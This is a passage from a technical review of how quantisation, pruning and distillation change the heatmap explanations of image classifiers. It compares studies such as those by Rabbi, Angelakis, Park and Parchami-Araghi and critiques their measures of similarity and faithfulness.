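r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of pixel i in the two heatmaps, and ā and b̄ are the average scores. The result is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for unrelated heatmaps and −1 for exact opposites. Rank correlation applies the same formula to the pixels' ranks instead of their scores.

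Unlike Pearson correlation, cosine similarity does not subtract the averages, so it can be very misleading. Suppose one heatmap gives three regions scores of 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 7, 6 and 5. The Pearson correlation is −1, but the cosine similarity is 0.96 because all the scores are positive.

Top-20% overlap is the area shared by the most important fifths of two heatmaps, divided by the total area those fifths cover. For two unrelated heatmaps, the fifths would share about 4% of the image and together cover about 36%, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.11. Structural similarity, which combines average brightness, contrast and local pattern, has no fixed chance level.

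### Five image networks at 8 and 4 bits

Rabbi and colleagues used these measures to compare five image networks with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They fine-tuned the networks on two small two-class datasets, one with 1,250 images of pizza and steak and the other with 1,000 images of bikes and bicycles in Bangladesh. Then they rounded the weights, choosing values that kept each layer's output as close as possible to the original's. The table shows how well the quantised networks' heatmaps matched those of the originals, averaged over both datasets.

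| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8-bit | Grad-CAM correlation, 4-bit | LIME correlation, 8-bit | LIME correlation, 4-bit | LIME top-20% overlap, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 |

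The choice of network mattered more than the number of bits. DenseNet161 at 4 bits matched its original far better than EfficientNet-B0 did at 8 bits. An overlap of 0.799 means that DenseNet161's two heatmaps shared about 89% of their top pixels. EfficientNet-B0's overlap of 0.143 is barely above chance.

The combined faithfulness score (insertion area minus deletion area) changed much less. For Grad-CAM, it changed by 0.02 or less in four of the networks, and for EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.243 to 0.309 at 8 bits. The LIME results varied more:

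| Network | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

Faithfulness was not consistently related to how much quantisation changed the explanations. MobileNetV2's LIME heatmaps changed a lot, yet their faithfulness score more than doubled. VGG19's heatmaps still had a correlation of 0.831 with the originals at 4 bits, but their faithfulness score fell the most. DenseNet161's heatmaps hardly changed, but their faithfulness score was only 0.110 before quantisation.

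This evidence is fairly weak because the study has no random heatmaps for comparison and uses only one filler for each test. It also tracks the probability of the class the original model predicted, which is the wrong class to track when the quantised model predicts a different one.

Rabbi and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They conclude from the changed heatmaps that quantisation can substantially alter how a model reaches its decisions, but from the stable deletion and insertion scores that it does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions.

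### Explaining the same model twice

LIME's heatmaps vary from run to run, even for the same model. A low correlation between the original model's heatmaps and the quantised model's is therefore evidence of a change only if heatmaps from two runs on the same model correlate much more strongly. Rabbi and colleagues do not report this baseline, LIME's random seeds or the number of perturbed copies LIME made of each input.

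Other studies show that the noise can be large or small. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), using 1,000 altered copies of the input each time. Only three features were in the top five in every run, and their order varied. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images gave an agreement score of 0.889 (1 is perfect) for the ranking of the ten most important regions. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs.

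*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines a baseline that a team could use:

consistency = [ 2 / (R(R − 1)) ] × Σ ρ(run a, run b)

R is the number of runs, ρ is the rank correlation, and the sum covers every pair of runs. Every run has to use the same division of the image into regions. *GLIME* (2023) fixes the random seed for that step and then runs LIME with ten different seeds, so that all the variation comes from the sampling.

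*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the sampling seed as well, which gives both models the same altered copies. But the heatmaps then share some sampling error, which can make the models look more alike than they are. Repeating the comparison with several seeds is safer.

If the two models got different copies, a standard correction estimates how similar their heatmaps would be without the noise:

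corrected r = r(original, quantised) / √[ r(original, original) × r(quantised, quantised) ]

If repeated explanations of the same model had a correlation of 0.88, correcting for that noise would raise VGG19's 4-bit result from 0.83 to 0.94, so most of the apparent change would be noise. The same correction would raise EfficientNet-B0's 8-bit result only from 0.23 to 0.26. Noise alone could explain the EfficientNet-B0 result only if two explanations of the same EfficientNet-B0 model also had a correlation of about 0.23.

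Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, yet EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM correlation was only 0.670. For every network and both methods, the 8-bit heatmaps were also closer than the 4-bit ones to the original model's heatmaps, a pattern that noise alone would not produce. Rabbi and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive to quantisation.

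But rounding may not be the only cause. For DenseNet161, the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the 8-bit and 4-bit versions had a correlation of 0.995 with each other, but only 0.977 and 0.975 with those of the original. Since 8-bit rounding causes much smaller errors than 4-bit rounding, we would expect the 8-bit version to be closer to the original than to the 4-bit one. Another part of the conversion may have affected both versions in the same way.

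EfficientNet-B0 may also have become a worse classifier. Its confidence on one bicycle photograph fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues write that accuracy fell only marginally, but do not publish the figures. The network's heatmaps very probably changed, but the study can't show how much, or whether the network came to rely on different evidence.

### Images whose label changed

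Rabbi and colleagues separately examined images that the original classified correctly and the quantised version got wrong. For these images, the average Grad-CAM correlations were negative for every network. At 8 bits, they ranged from −0.63 to −0.05 for the food images and from −0.36 to −0.11 for the bikes and bicycles. The 4-bit results were similar, and the top-20% overlap was generally below 0.12. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that when quantisation changes a label, the model usually relies on different parts of the image.

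There is a simpler explanation if each heatmap shows the evidence for that model's own answer. Suppose four regions of an image provide the following evidence for pizza, and negative numbers count as evidence for steak:

| Model | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Pizza |
| Quantised | 2.8 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −2.7 | −0.1 | Steak |

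The two models use almost the same evidence, but the small differences change the prediction from pizza to steak. Grad-CAM shows only the evidence in favour of a class, so the original's heatmap for pizza is 3, 1, 0, 0 and the quantised model's heatmap for steak is 0, 0, 1.1, 2.7. The correlation between these heatmaps is −0.70, but it is above 0.99 when both heatmaps explain pizza.

Rabbi and colleagues do not state which class these heatmaps explain. Unrelated heatmaps would have an average correlation of about zero, so the consistently negative results suggest that the two models' heatmaps explain opposite classes. They also don't state how many images they tested. Even if they tested all 2,250, a one-point fall in accuracy would be a net loss of only about 22 correct classifications. Producing both models' heatmaps for the same class, and then for the other, would show whether the evidence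 had moved to different parts of the image.

### A much closer match in medical images

Angelakis trained 210 small vision transformers on seven medical image datasets, converted each to 8 bits, and reports almost no change in predictions or heatmaps. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them together. In this design, called qZACH-ViT, the output score is exactly the average of the patch scores, so these scores provide a built-in heatmap.

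Only 240 of 964,920 predictions changed, an agreement rate of 99.975%. Across 3,600 pairs of heatmaps, the average rank correlation was 0.994, and the heatmaps shared 97% of their top tenth, compared with 10% by chance. The average cosine similarity was 0.99996, but this figure means little because it was still 0.963 when Angelakis replaced all the weights with random values. The same replacement reduced the rank correlation to −0.163 and the shared part of the top tenth to 11%.

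A third of the networks used RASO, a training method that rewards a network for keeping its heatmaps the same despite rounding. Where this goal conflicts with accurate classification, RASO removes the conflicting part of the weight update. It reduced changed predictions from 95 to 56 out of 321,640. But ordinary training already gave 99.97% agreement, so RASO is not the main reason for the close match.

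The main reason is probably that Angelakis compared two versions that round the weights and activations in the same places. He trained each network with simulated 8-bit rounding, then compared it with its conversion to real 8-bit arithmetic. The result shows that the conversion worked, but not how much the heatmaps would differ from those of a full-precision network. The study's full-precision network doesn't have the built-in heatmaps.

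Angelakis also reports that every changed prediction had been close, with the winning class leading by no more than twice the largest change in any class score. This had to be true, because two scores that each move by at most a certain amount can't erase a lead of more than twice that amount.

These well-preserved heatmaps were not especially faithful. For the networks trained with RASO, their insertion score was 0.364, slightly worse than the 0.376 for random heatmaps. Their deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.339, compared with 0.376 for random heatmaps.

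### Earlier studies

*Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment* (Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin, 2023) found large differences between four of PyTorch's ready-made networks and their 8-bit versions on 50,000 photographs. Its heatmaps came from EigenCAM, which finds the main pattern in the last layer's activations without using gradients or choosing a class.

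| Network | How PyTorch quantised it | Fall in accuracy (points) | Average heatmap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | After training | 0.26 | 29 |
| MobileNetV2 | During training | 0.22 | 80 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | After training | 2.58 | 91 |
| MobileNetV3 | During training | 1.04 | 97 |

The difference between two heatmaps is the root mean square error of their grey values, which range from 0 to 255. Two unrelated heatmaps with evenly spread grey values would differ by about 104, and three of the four networks had differences close to that. Rogers and colleagues conclude that quantised networks use different features and regions.

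EigenCAM itself could have caused some of these differences. Its main pattern is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. Unless the software corrects for this, a tiny change in the activations can swap the light and dark areas of the heatmap. Rogers and colleagues do not describe a check for such reversals.

Rogers and colleagues also used the heatmaps to locate objects in the 2,500 images with the largest differences. The overlap with the objects' true positions was 0.016 to 0.106 percentage points higher for the quantised networks. They count this as better performance, but such small gains, without a measure of uncertainty, are poor evidence of improvement.

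To find where in a network the damage starts, Chung and colleagues rounded VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4 bits one layer at a time, from the first layer to the last. After each step, they compared the heatmaps for 500 photographs with those from the original network. Activation errors grew most in the middle or later layers, but rounding the early layers changed the heatmaps most. LRP heatmaps changed less than those from Grad-CAM or integrated gradients.

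Chung and colleagues suggest keeping the early layers at higher precision. However, they always rounded those layers first, when the heatmaps still matched the original model's perfectly and their similarity had the furthest to fall. Rounding the layers in reverse order, or one at a time with the others at full precision, would show whether the early layers matter more. They also describe the changed heatmaps as unfaithful, but they measured only similarity to the original model's heatmaps.

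### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for their results.

| Study | Versions compared | Explanations | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | Full precision and rounded weights, 8 and 4 bits | Grad-CAM, LIME | Almost perfect to almost none, depending on the network |
| Angelakis | Simulated and real 8-bit rounding | Built-in heatmaps | Almost perfect |
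| Rogers and colleagues | Full precision and ready-made 8-bit versions | EigenCAM | Mostly poor |
| Chung and colleagues | Full precision and 4 bits, layer by layer | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP | Worse as more layers are rounded |

Network design clearly affects how well heatmaps are preserved under quantisation. DenseNet161's heatmaps were preserved at 4 bits without any special training, while EfficientNet-B0's were not preserved even at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B0's result to the way it scales its depth, width and image size, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 both filter each feature map separately. Each filter then has only a few weights, so rounding errors average out less.

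Extra training is another possible cause. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that retraining the same text classifier with a different seed changed which words LIME ranked in the top 20%. Quantisation-aware training also changes the weights, so a difference from the original may not come from rounding. But extra training can't explain all of Rogers and colleagues' results, because ShuffleNetV2 was quantised after training and still matched poorly.

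One experiment could separate these causes. A team would train a full-precision network, train it again with a different seed, and make a quantisation-aware version and its 8-bit conversion. It would then explain all four models with the same method, the same altered copies and several seeds:

- The difference between the two full-precision networks shows how much heatmaps vary from training alone.
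- The difference between the original and the quantisation-aware version combines rounding with extra training. If it is no larger than the difference between the two full-precision networks, there is no sign that rounding mattered.
- The difference between the quantisation-aware version and its conversion is the one that Angelakis measured.

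## Pruned and distilled models, and training them to keep the original's explanations

Pruning deletes parts of a network and distillation trains a different one, so both can change how a model reaches its answers more than quantisation can. Published results on pruning look contradictory. One study reports badly corrupted explanations, two report clearer ones, and another reports little effect until most of the network is removed.

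### Corrupted maps and clearer maps

Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons. Prediction performance did not noticeably change, but most of the popular explanation methods gave badly corrupted explanations. According to *Smaller is Better*, Tan did not retrain the network after pruning. Tan tested explanation preservation, meaning whether an explanation stays the same when a model loses parts it hardly needs. The result does not show whether the new explanations describe the pruned network.

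Pruning a small part of a network can change its heatmap a lot while barely changing its score. Suppose a model computes f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(100x), and pruning removes the second term. The score changes by at most 0.01. But the gradient, which was 1 + cos(100x) and swung between 0 and 2 with small changes in x, is now always 1. Each gradient is correct for its own model. The new gradient is also far less noisy, so pruning could produce a cleaner heatmap that matches the original's poorly.

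Two studies from September 2025, by overlapping teams, did find cleaner maps. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, the researchers removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easy classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values from before training and retrained them. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%.

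They inspected the maps by eye, ran the ROAD removal test, and extracted "concepts", which are groups of image patches that activate the network in similar ways.

| Weights removed | Maps, by eye | Faithfulness of gradients | Faithfulness of integrated gradients | Concepts for "parachute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Sharper | Better, with the peak at 20% | About the same | Mostly canopies |
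| 30% | Sharper | Better than unpruned | Starting to improve | Canopies mixed with unrelated textures |
| 50–70% | Noisy again | Better than unpruned | Best | Mostly mixed or irrelevant by 70% |

With integrated gradients, the heavily pruned networks had noisier maps than the moderately pruned ones but better faithfulness scores. Someone choosing a pruning level by how clean the maps looked would have rejected the levels that scored best. The evidence on concepts is limited because it covers one class and depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the patches.

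*Smaller is Better* covers traffic-sign classifiers with 10–20% of their weights or filters removed. The researchers judged the pruned networks' maps clearer and more focused, but their measurements of focus did not support this. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when a map spreads its scores evenly and 1 when one pixel has the entire score. Pruning after training changed the index by at most 0.03. Removing whole filters before training made the maps much less focused for one network on American signs, lowering the index by 0.21 to 0.25.

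On the American signs, accuracy mostly fell faster for pruned networks than for unpruned ones as the highest-ranked pixels were removed. In the study, a faster drop counts as better faithfulness. On the German signs, the curves for pruned and unpruned networks overlapped.

A steeper curve may also mean that a pruned network is less robust to missing pixels. One unpruned ResNet-18 kept almost all its accuracy as its top-ranked pixels were removed. The study concludes that the network's explanations were unfaithful, but the network may have had enough spare capacity to classify images without those pixels. Repeating the test on each network with pixels removed in random order would help to separate these possibilities.

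Some of the traffic-sign networks, like those in Tan's study, weren't retrained after pruning, but their maps still looked clear. So a lack of retraining can't be the whole reason for the corruption that Tan found.

### What people made of the maps

In *Less is More*, Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023) pruned the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network on ImageNette, retraining it after each step, and made Grad-CAM heatmaps at several levels of pruning. They gave 37,500 tasks to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

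In a pre-study, workers saw a heatmap from the original network beside one from a pruned network and chose the more reasonable one. Among those with a preference, 53.4% favoured the pruned network that kept half its weights over the original, and 47.1% favoured the one that kept a thirty-second. This is the main evidence that light pruning raises perceived explainability and heavy pruning lowers it.

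The larger follow-up barely reproduced the first of these preferences. Workers gave 15,000 ratings on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they preferred the half-size network to the original by 0.013, the quarter-size network by 0.010 and the eighth-size network by 0.027. Each average covers 2,500 ratings with a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error is about 0.02 and none of these preferences is distinguishable from chance.

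In the last experiment, workers saw only the 10% of the photograph that the heatmap marked as most important, and they had to name the object.

| Weights remaining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All | 85.84% |
| 1/2 | 86.40% |
| 1/4 | 82.08% |
| 1/8 | 81.20% |
| 1/32 | 81.32% |

Weber and colleagues conclude that halving the network is a "sweet spot", but the half-size network gave only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500 than the original. The quarter-size network gave 94 fewer, so the drop is better supported than the gain. The effect also varied by class. In the quarter-size network, recognition of parachutes fell from 88% to 71%, while recognition of dogs rose from 90% to 96%.

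Neither experiment tested faithfulness. For one photograph of a chainsaw, the original network's mask kept a person's pose and a tree, and one of five workers recognised the object. The quarter-size network's mask kept the saw, and all five recognised it. If the original network relied on the pose and the tree, its mask was accurate even though most workers couldn't recognise the chainsaw from it.

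### Faithfulness after pruning

In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues tested networks that do several tasks at once, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene and estimating its distance from the camera. Grad-CAM explains classes, so they sorted the predicted distances into five ranges and the surface directions into eight, and explained each group separately.

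The test removes segments of the image in order of importance and measures how much the output changes. For the labelling task, it divides each output by the output for the intact image, which makes models with different levels of confidence easier to compare. The explanations stayed faithful until about 75% of the network was removed for distance estimates, and mostly stayed faithful until about 90% for the other tasks.

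Removing individual weights did less damage than removing whole filters or channels. However, each pruning method was tested with a different network or training set-up, so the difference may not come from the pruning method. Demetriou and colleagues consider the damage at high pruning levels a minor risk, because networks pruned that far also performed too badly to deploy.

The studies fit together better once we separate what they measured:

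| Study | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Preservation | Badly corrupted |
| Weber and colleagues | Plausibility | Little change at half the weights, worse recognition beyond that |
| *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* | Plausibility and faithfulness | Clearer maps up to 30%; faithfulness gains depend on the method |
| *Smaller is Better* | Plausibility and faithfulness | Clearer by eye; more faithful on one dataset of two |
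| Demetriou and colleagues | Faithfulness | Mostly stable up to 75–90% |

Tan's result is compatible with that of Demetriou and colleagues, because a map can change completely and still describe the pruned network. But results also differ among the studies that measured faithfulness. The two 2025 studies found that pruning sometimes improved faithfulness, while Demetriou and colleagues found that faithfulness mostly stayed level. The studies used different networks, explanation methods and removal tests, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

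The type of network may matter too. *Transferring Visual Explanations* cites a comparison in which pruned convolutional networks tended to show a trade-off between accuracy and well-placed heatmaps, while the two were more closely linked in vision transformers.

### Why a student can copy answers without copying reasons

If two features always occur together in the training images, a distilled student can use either one and still match the teacher's outputs perfectly.

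The Waterbirds dataset was designed to create this situation. Its training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and some of its test photographs reverse the backgrounds. On the training photographs, a student that relies only on the background can give all the same answers as a teacher that relies only on the bird.

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, distilled a teacher that had learned to focus on the birds. Four different students learned the background instead, so they were right on only 20.5% to 27.5% of the reversed photographs, where guessing would give 50%.

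Students also diverge from their teachers on ordinary data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, a ResNet-18 student nearly matched its ResNet-34 teacher's accuracy (71.8% against 73.3%) but agreed with it on only 81.2% of images. A ResNet-18 trained without the teacher agreed with it on 76.8%. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that distilled students' Grad-CAM maps are closer to the teacher's than those of an independently trained model. Distillation therefore passes on some of the teacher's behaviour, even though it trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs.

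### How the loss and the student's design affect the maps

*Transferring Visual Explanations*, from September 2026, examines how the settings of distillation affect heatmaps. Its loss combines the correct labels with the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × T² × distance(teacher, student)

The weight α sets how much the teacher influences training. The temperature T divides the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, so a higher T gives the less likely classes more probability. The researchers distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34. They made coarse heatmaps with Grad-CAM and fine ones with Guided Grad-CAM, then measured how much of each heatmap fell on the object in the photograph.

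| α | T | Accuracy | Coarse map on object | Fine map on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | – | 73.3% | 9.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 74.0% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 74.0% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 73.3% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 73.4% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 71.6% | 7.7% | 16.1% |

The explanations kept their coarse location when the teacher's weight was low, but they lost some fine detail at every setting. A weight of 0.9 made everything worse, including accuracy.

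The table does not support the study's conclusion that α matters much more than temperature. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the coarse figure from 8.2% to 9.5%, and reducing T from 4 to 1 raised it to 9.7%. Changing T between 4 and 10 made little difference.

A second experiment paired three teachers with four students. The ranges cover the different teachers.

| Student | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after |
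|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 6.3% | 8.2–8.3% | 22.8% | 18.3–18.7% |
| MobileNetV4 | 6.9% | 7.0–7.5% | 15.9% | 12.3–12.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.6% | 7.0–7.7% | 4.5% | 5.9–6.0% |
| Vision transformer, convolutional teachers | 5.2% | 7.3–7.9% | 6.9% | 8.4–8.7% |
| Vision transformer, larger transformer as teacher | 5.2% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 3.2% |

The choice of teacher hardly mattered for the three convolutional students. The ResNet-34 had almost the same figures whether it learned from a deeper ResNet, an EfficientNet or a transformer. The study attributes this to the student's design, which limits what it can learn from a teacher. Its summary that convolutional students lose fine detail is wrong for EfficientNet-B0, which gained some. The transformer student lost half its fine detail when it learned from a larger transformer, whose own figure was also 3.2%.

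The size of these effects is uncertain because the undistilled ResNet-34 had a coarse figure of 9.2% in one experiment and 6.3% in the other, with the same accuracy. The distilled figure of 8.3% is better than one baseline and worse than the other. Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so the fine maps partly reflect edges in the image.

The study compares each student's map only with the object's outline, not with the teacher's map. It can therefore show whether a student's maps came to match the outline better or worse, but not whether the student learned to rely on the same features as its teacher.

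### Adding the heatmap to the training loss

If matching outputs isn't enough, the training can also reward matching explanations. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, add a term to the loss for this purpose:

total loss = L + β × Σ ‖ Mₛ/‖Mₛ‖ − Mₜ/‖Mₜ‖ ‖

- **L** is the ordinary loss for the task. In distillation, it includes the distance between the teacher's and the student's outputs.
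- **Mₜ and Mₛ** are the heatmaps of the teacher (the original model) and the student (the compressed one) for the same image.
- **‖M‖** is the length of a map, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Dividing by it removes differences in overall brightness, so only the pattern counts.
- **The outer bars** measure the distance between the two rescaled maps.
- **Σ** adds up the distances for all the layers chosen for matching. Park and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer.
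- **β** sets how much the maps count. They used 50 or 100.

Suppose the teacher's map gives two regions the values 3 and 4. Dividing by the map's length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. A student's map of 4 and 3 becomes 0.8 and 0.6. The distance between the two scaled maps is about 0.28, so with β = 50 the penalty is about 14. A student's map of 6 and 8 gets no penalty because it has the same pattern as the teacher's.

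Park and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The simplest is the sum of the squared activations of all feature maps, which shows where the network is active but not for which class. The second is Grad-CAM for the teacher's top class. The third is Grad-CAM with randomly chosen feature maps left out at each training step, so that the student can't just imitate one fixed map.

They tested this on a VGG-16 network trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. The smallest student had an eighth of the original's channels in each layer and about a fiftieth of its parameters. The table uses the randomised version of the map. Overlap is the chance, in per cent, that a random pixel on the object scores higher than a random pixel off it, so guessing gives 50.

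| Network | Average precision | Overlap with object | Hottest point on object | Cosine similarity to teacher's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21% | – |
| Smallest student, plain distillation | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26% | 0.563 |
| Smallest student, with matching | 80.86 | 88.06 | 79.12% | 0.842 |
| 97% of weights pruned, plain | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43% | 0.790 |
| 97% of weights pruned, with matching | 89.96 | 88.45 | 79.25% | 0.920 |

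Matching restored almost all the lost overlap and made the compressed networks more accurate. The simplest map, which has no class information, helped much less with overlap, and the smallest student reached only 81.99.

Park and colleagues say that compressed networks can classify images correctly but focus on the wrong part of the image. They compare heatmaps only on images that each network classified correctly, so a weak student's mistakes do not count against its heatmaps. The smallest student's heatmaps were displaced, but it was also a much worse classifier than its teacher overall.

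The damage was smaller on ImageNet, where a single object usually fills the centre of the picture. After removing 60% of a network's weights, its maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original's, and after removing 90% the similarity was 0.925. At 90% pruning, matching still raised the overlap from 75.43 to 80.63, close to the original's 81.64, with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Two other ways to pass on explanations

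Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call their version explanation-enhanced distillation. Its loss is

distillation loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations)

Both explanations are for the class the teacher predicts, and λ sets how much they count in the loss. This loss rewards the same thing as Park and colleagues' loss, because the squared distance between two maps of length 1 is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). The two methods differ mainly in which explanations they use. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use Grad-CAM for ordinary networks and the built-in explanations of B-cos networks. B-cos networks are designed so that their computation for an input can be summarised as a single weighted sum.

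The gains were largest when training data were scarce. With 50 images per class from ImageNet, matching explanations raised a student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% and its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, accuracy did not change and agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. Matching is therefore unlikely to make a student's decisions much more like the original's when data are plentiful.

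Matching explanations also takes more computation than plain distillation, because the teacher has to explain each image as well as classify it. One way to reduce this computation is to generate the teacher's explanations once, store them, and crop or flip them along with the training images. With 50 images per class, a B-cos student trained on stored explanations reached 38.7% accuracy, compared with 33.4% with stored outputs alone and 45.4% with freshly computed explanations.

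*Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* (Alharbi, Vu and Thai, 2021) describes XDistillation, which first trains a small, separate autoencoder to predict the teacher's SHAP map from the image. It then freezes the autoencoder and feeds its output into the student's final classifier, along with the student's own features. No term in the loss compares the student's explanations with the teacher's.

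On small colour photographs, XDistillation raised accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%. The share of important regions with the same sign in both models' explanations rose from 68.3% to 70.5% for SHAP and from 56.1% to 62% for Grad-CAM. These gains are modest, and some of them could come from the extra network, which gave the student 27% more parameters. Alharbi and colleagues did not compare this student with a plain one of the same size.

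| Method | How the teacher's explanation enters | Extra parameters in the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Penalty on the difference between heatmaps | None |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Penalty on the difference between explanations, fresh or stored | None |
| Alharbi and colleagues | Predicted SHAP map as an additional input to the classifier | 27% |

In XDistillation, the autoencoder's map is a prediction of the teacher's explanation. A team might want to show it to users because the device already computes it, but presenting it as the reason for the student's decision would repeat the lender's mistake of explaining the wrong model.

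### What matching maps can hide

A student trained to match explanations also copies the teacher's faults. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a teacher trained to keep its attribution inside the box around each object. The teacher placed 75.7% of its attribution inside the boxes, but it highlighted only a small part of each object, so its maps overlapped the boxes by 21.3%. Training a student to match these explanations raised its share inside the box from 60.1% to 71.1% but lowered its overlap from 31.6% to 24.8%.

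The Waterbirds teacher had faults too. It misclassified at least 35% of the reversed photographs, so even a perfect copy of it would do the same. This minimum follows from the results of one plain student, which was right on 20.5% of these photographs and agreed with the teacher on 55.5%. In a two-class task, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Both were right on at most 20.5%, so both were wrong on at least 35%.

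A student can also match the map without matching the computation, because Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against a class. Suppose a teacher and a student add up the evidence for pneumonia from three regions of an X-ray:

| Model | Left lung | Right lung | Corner label | Score | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3 | 4 | −0.1 | 6.9 | 3, 4, 0 |
| Student | 3 | 4 | −5 | 2 | 3, 4, 0 |

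The maps are identical, so the matching penalty is zero. But the label in the corner cancels most of the student's evidence for pneumonia, and the map does not show this effect. Matching the outputs as well would reveal the difference on the training images, unless the label rarely appeared in them.

Each cell in the last feature maps draws on a much larger part of the image than the block it covers, so a hot cell over the lung may contain information from elsewhere. Rescaling the maps also hides how strong the evidence was.

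An experiment with shifted images shows that students learn whatever explanation maps they are trained to match. A vision transformer's explanations normally change when the image moves by a few pixels, and become similar again when it has moved by 16, the width of a patch. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained a transformer to match a convolutional teacher whose explanations repeat every 4 pixels, and the student's explanations adopted the same pattern. When they used stored maps that moved exactly with the image, the student's explanations became almost perfectly stable under shifts. The teacher's explanations are not that stable, so the student can't have learned this from the teacher's computation.

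However, training a student to match the teacher's explanations changes more than its explanation map. On the reversed Waterbirds photographs, it raised a MobileNet student's accuracy from 22.3% to 36.0% and its agreement with the teacher from 57.0% to 68.2%. A student that had only learned to fake its map would not be expected to improve on new backgrounds. But 36% is worse than guessing, so the student still relied heavily on the background.

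Another check is to use explanation methods that were not used in training. Park and colleagues matched Grad-CAM maps during training, then explained the smallest student with three other methods, all of which pass relevance back through the layers. The last column gives the share of the lost overlap that matching restored.

| Explanation method | Teacher | Plain student | Matched student | Loss restored |
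|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (used in training) | 88.79 | 78.74 | 88.06 | 93% |
| Excitation Backprop | 84.14 | 76.31 | 82.31 | 77% |
| RAP | 84.54 | 80.85 | 83.53 | 73% |
| LRP | 85.29 | 79.60 | 82.46 | 50% |

All of them improved, but Grad-CAM improved most, so judging the student by Grad-CAM alone would exaggerate how much of the teacher's behaviour it had learned.

Park and colleagues also ran ROAR, and the matched student's maps did almost as well as the teacher's. This is weak evidence about the student, because ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the student itself.

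Matching also makes the maps less useful as a warning, because they may now agree even when the team should repeat its validation. Park and colleagues warn that their method could create a false sense of security.

Anyone who deploys a matched student should therefore test it in ways that training did not reward:

- Explain it with a method that was not in the loss, and compare the result with that of a plainly distilled student.
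- Run removal tests on the student itself, with a random baseline. The maps from Angelakis's RASO training were well preserved but did no better than random ones at insertion.
- Change the suspected shortcut directly, for example by removing a hospital's stamp from an X-ray or swapping the background, and see whether the student's answers change.

These checks suit image models. Researchers instead examine the internal features of pruned language models and the written reasoning of distilled reasoning models.

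### Using relevance scores to decide what to compress

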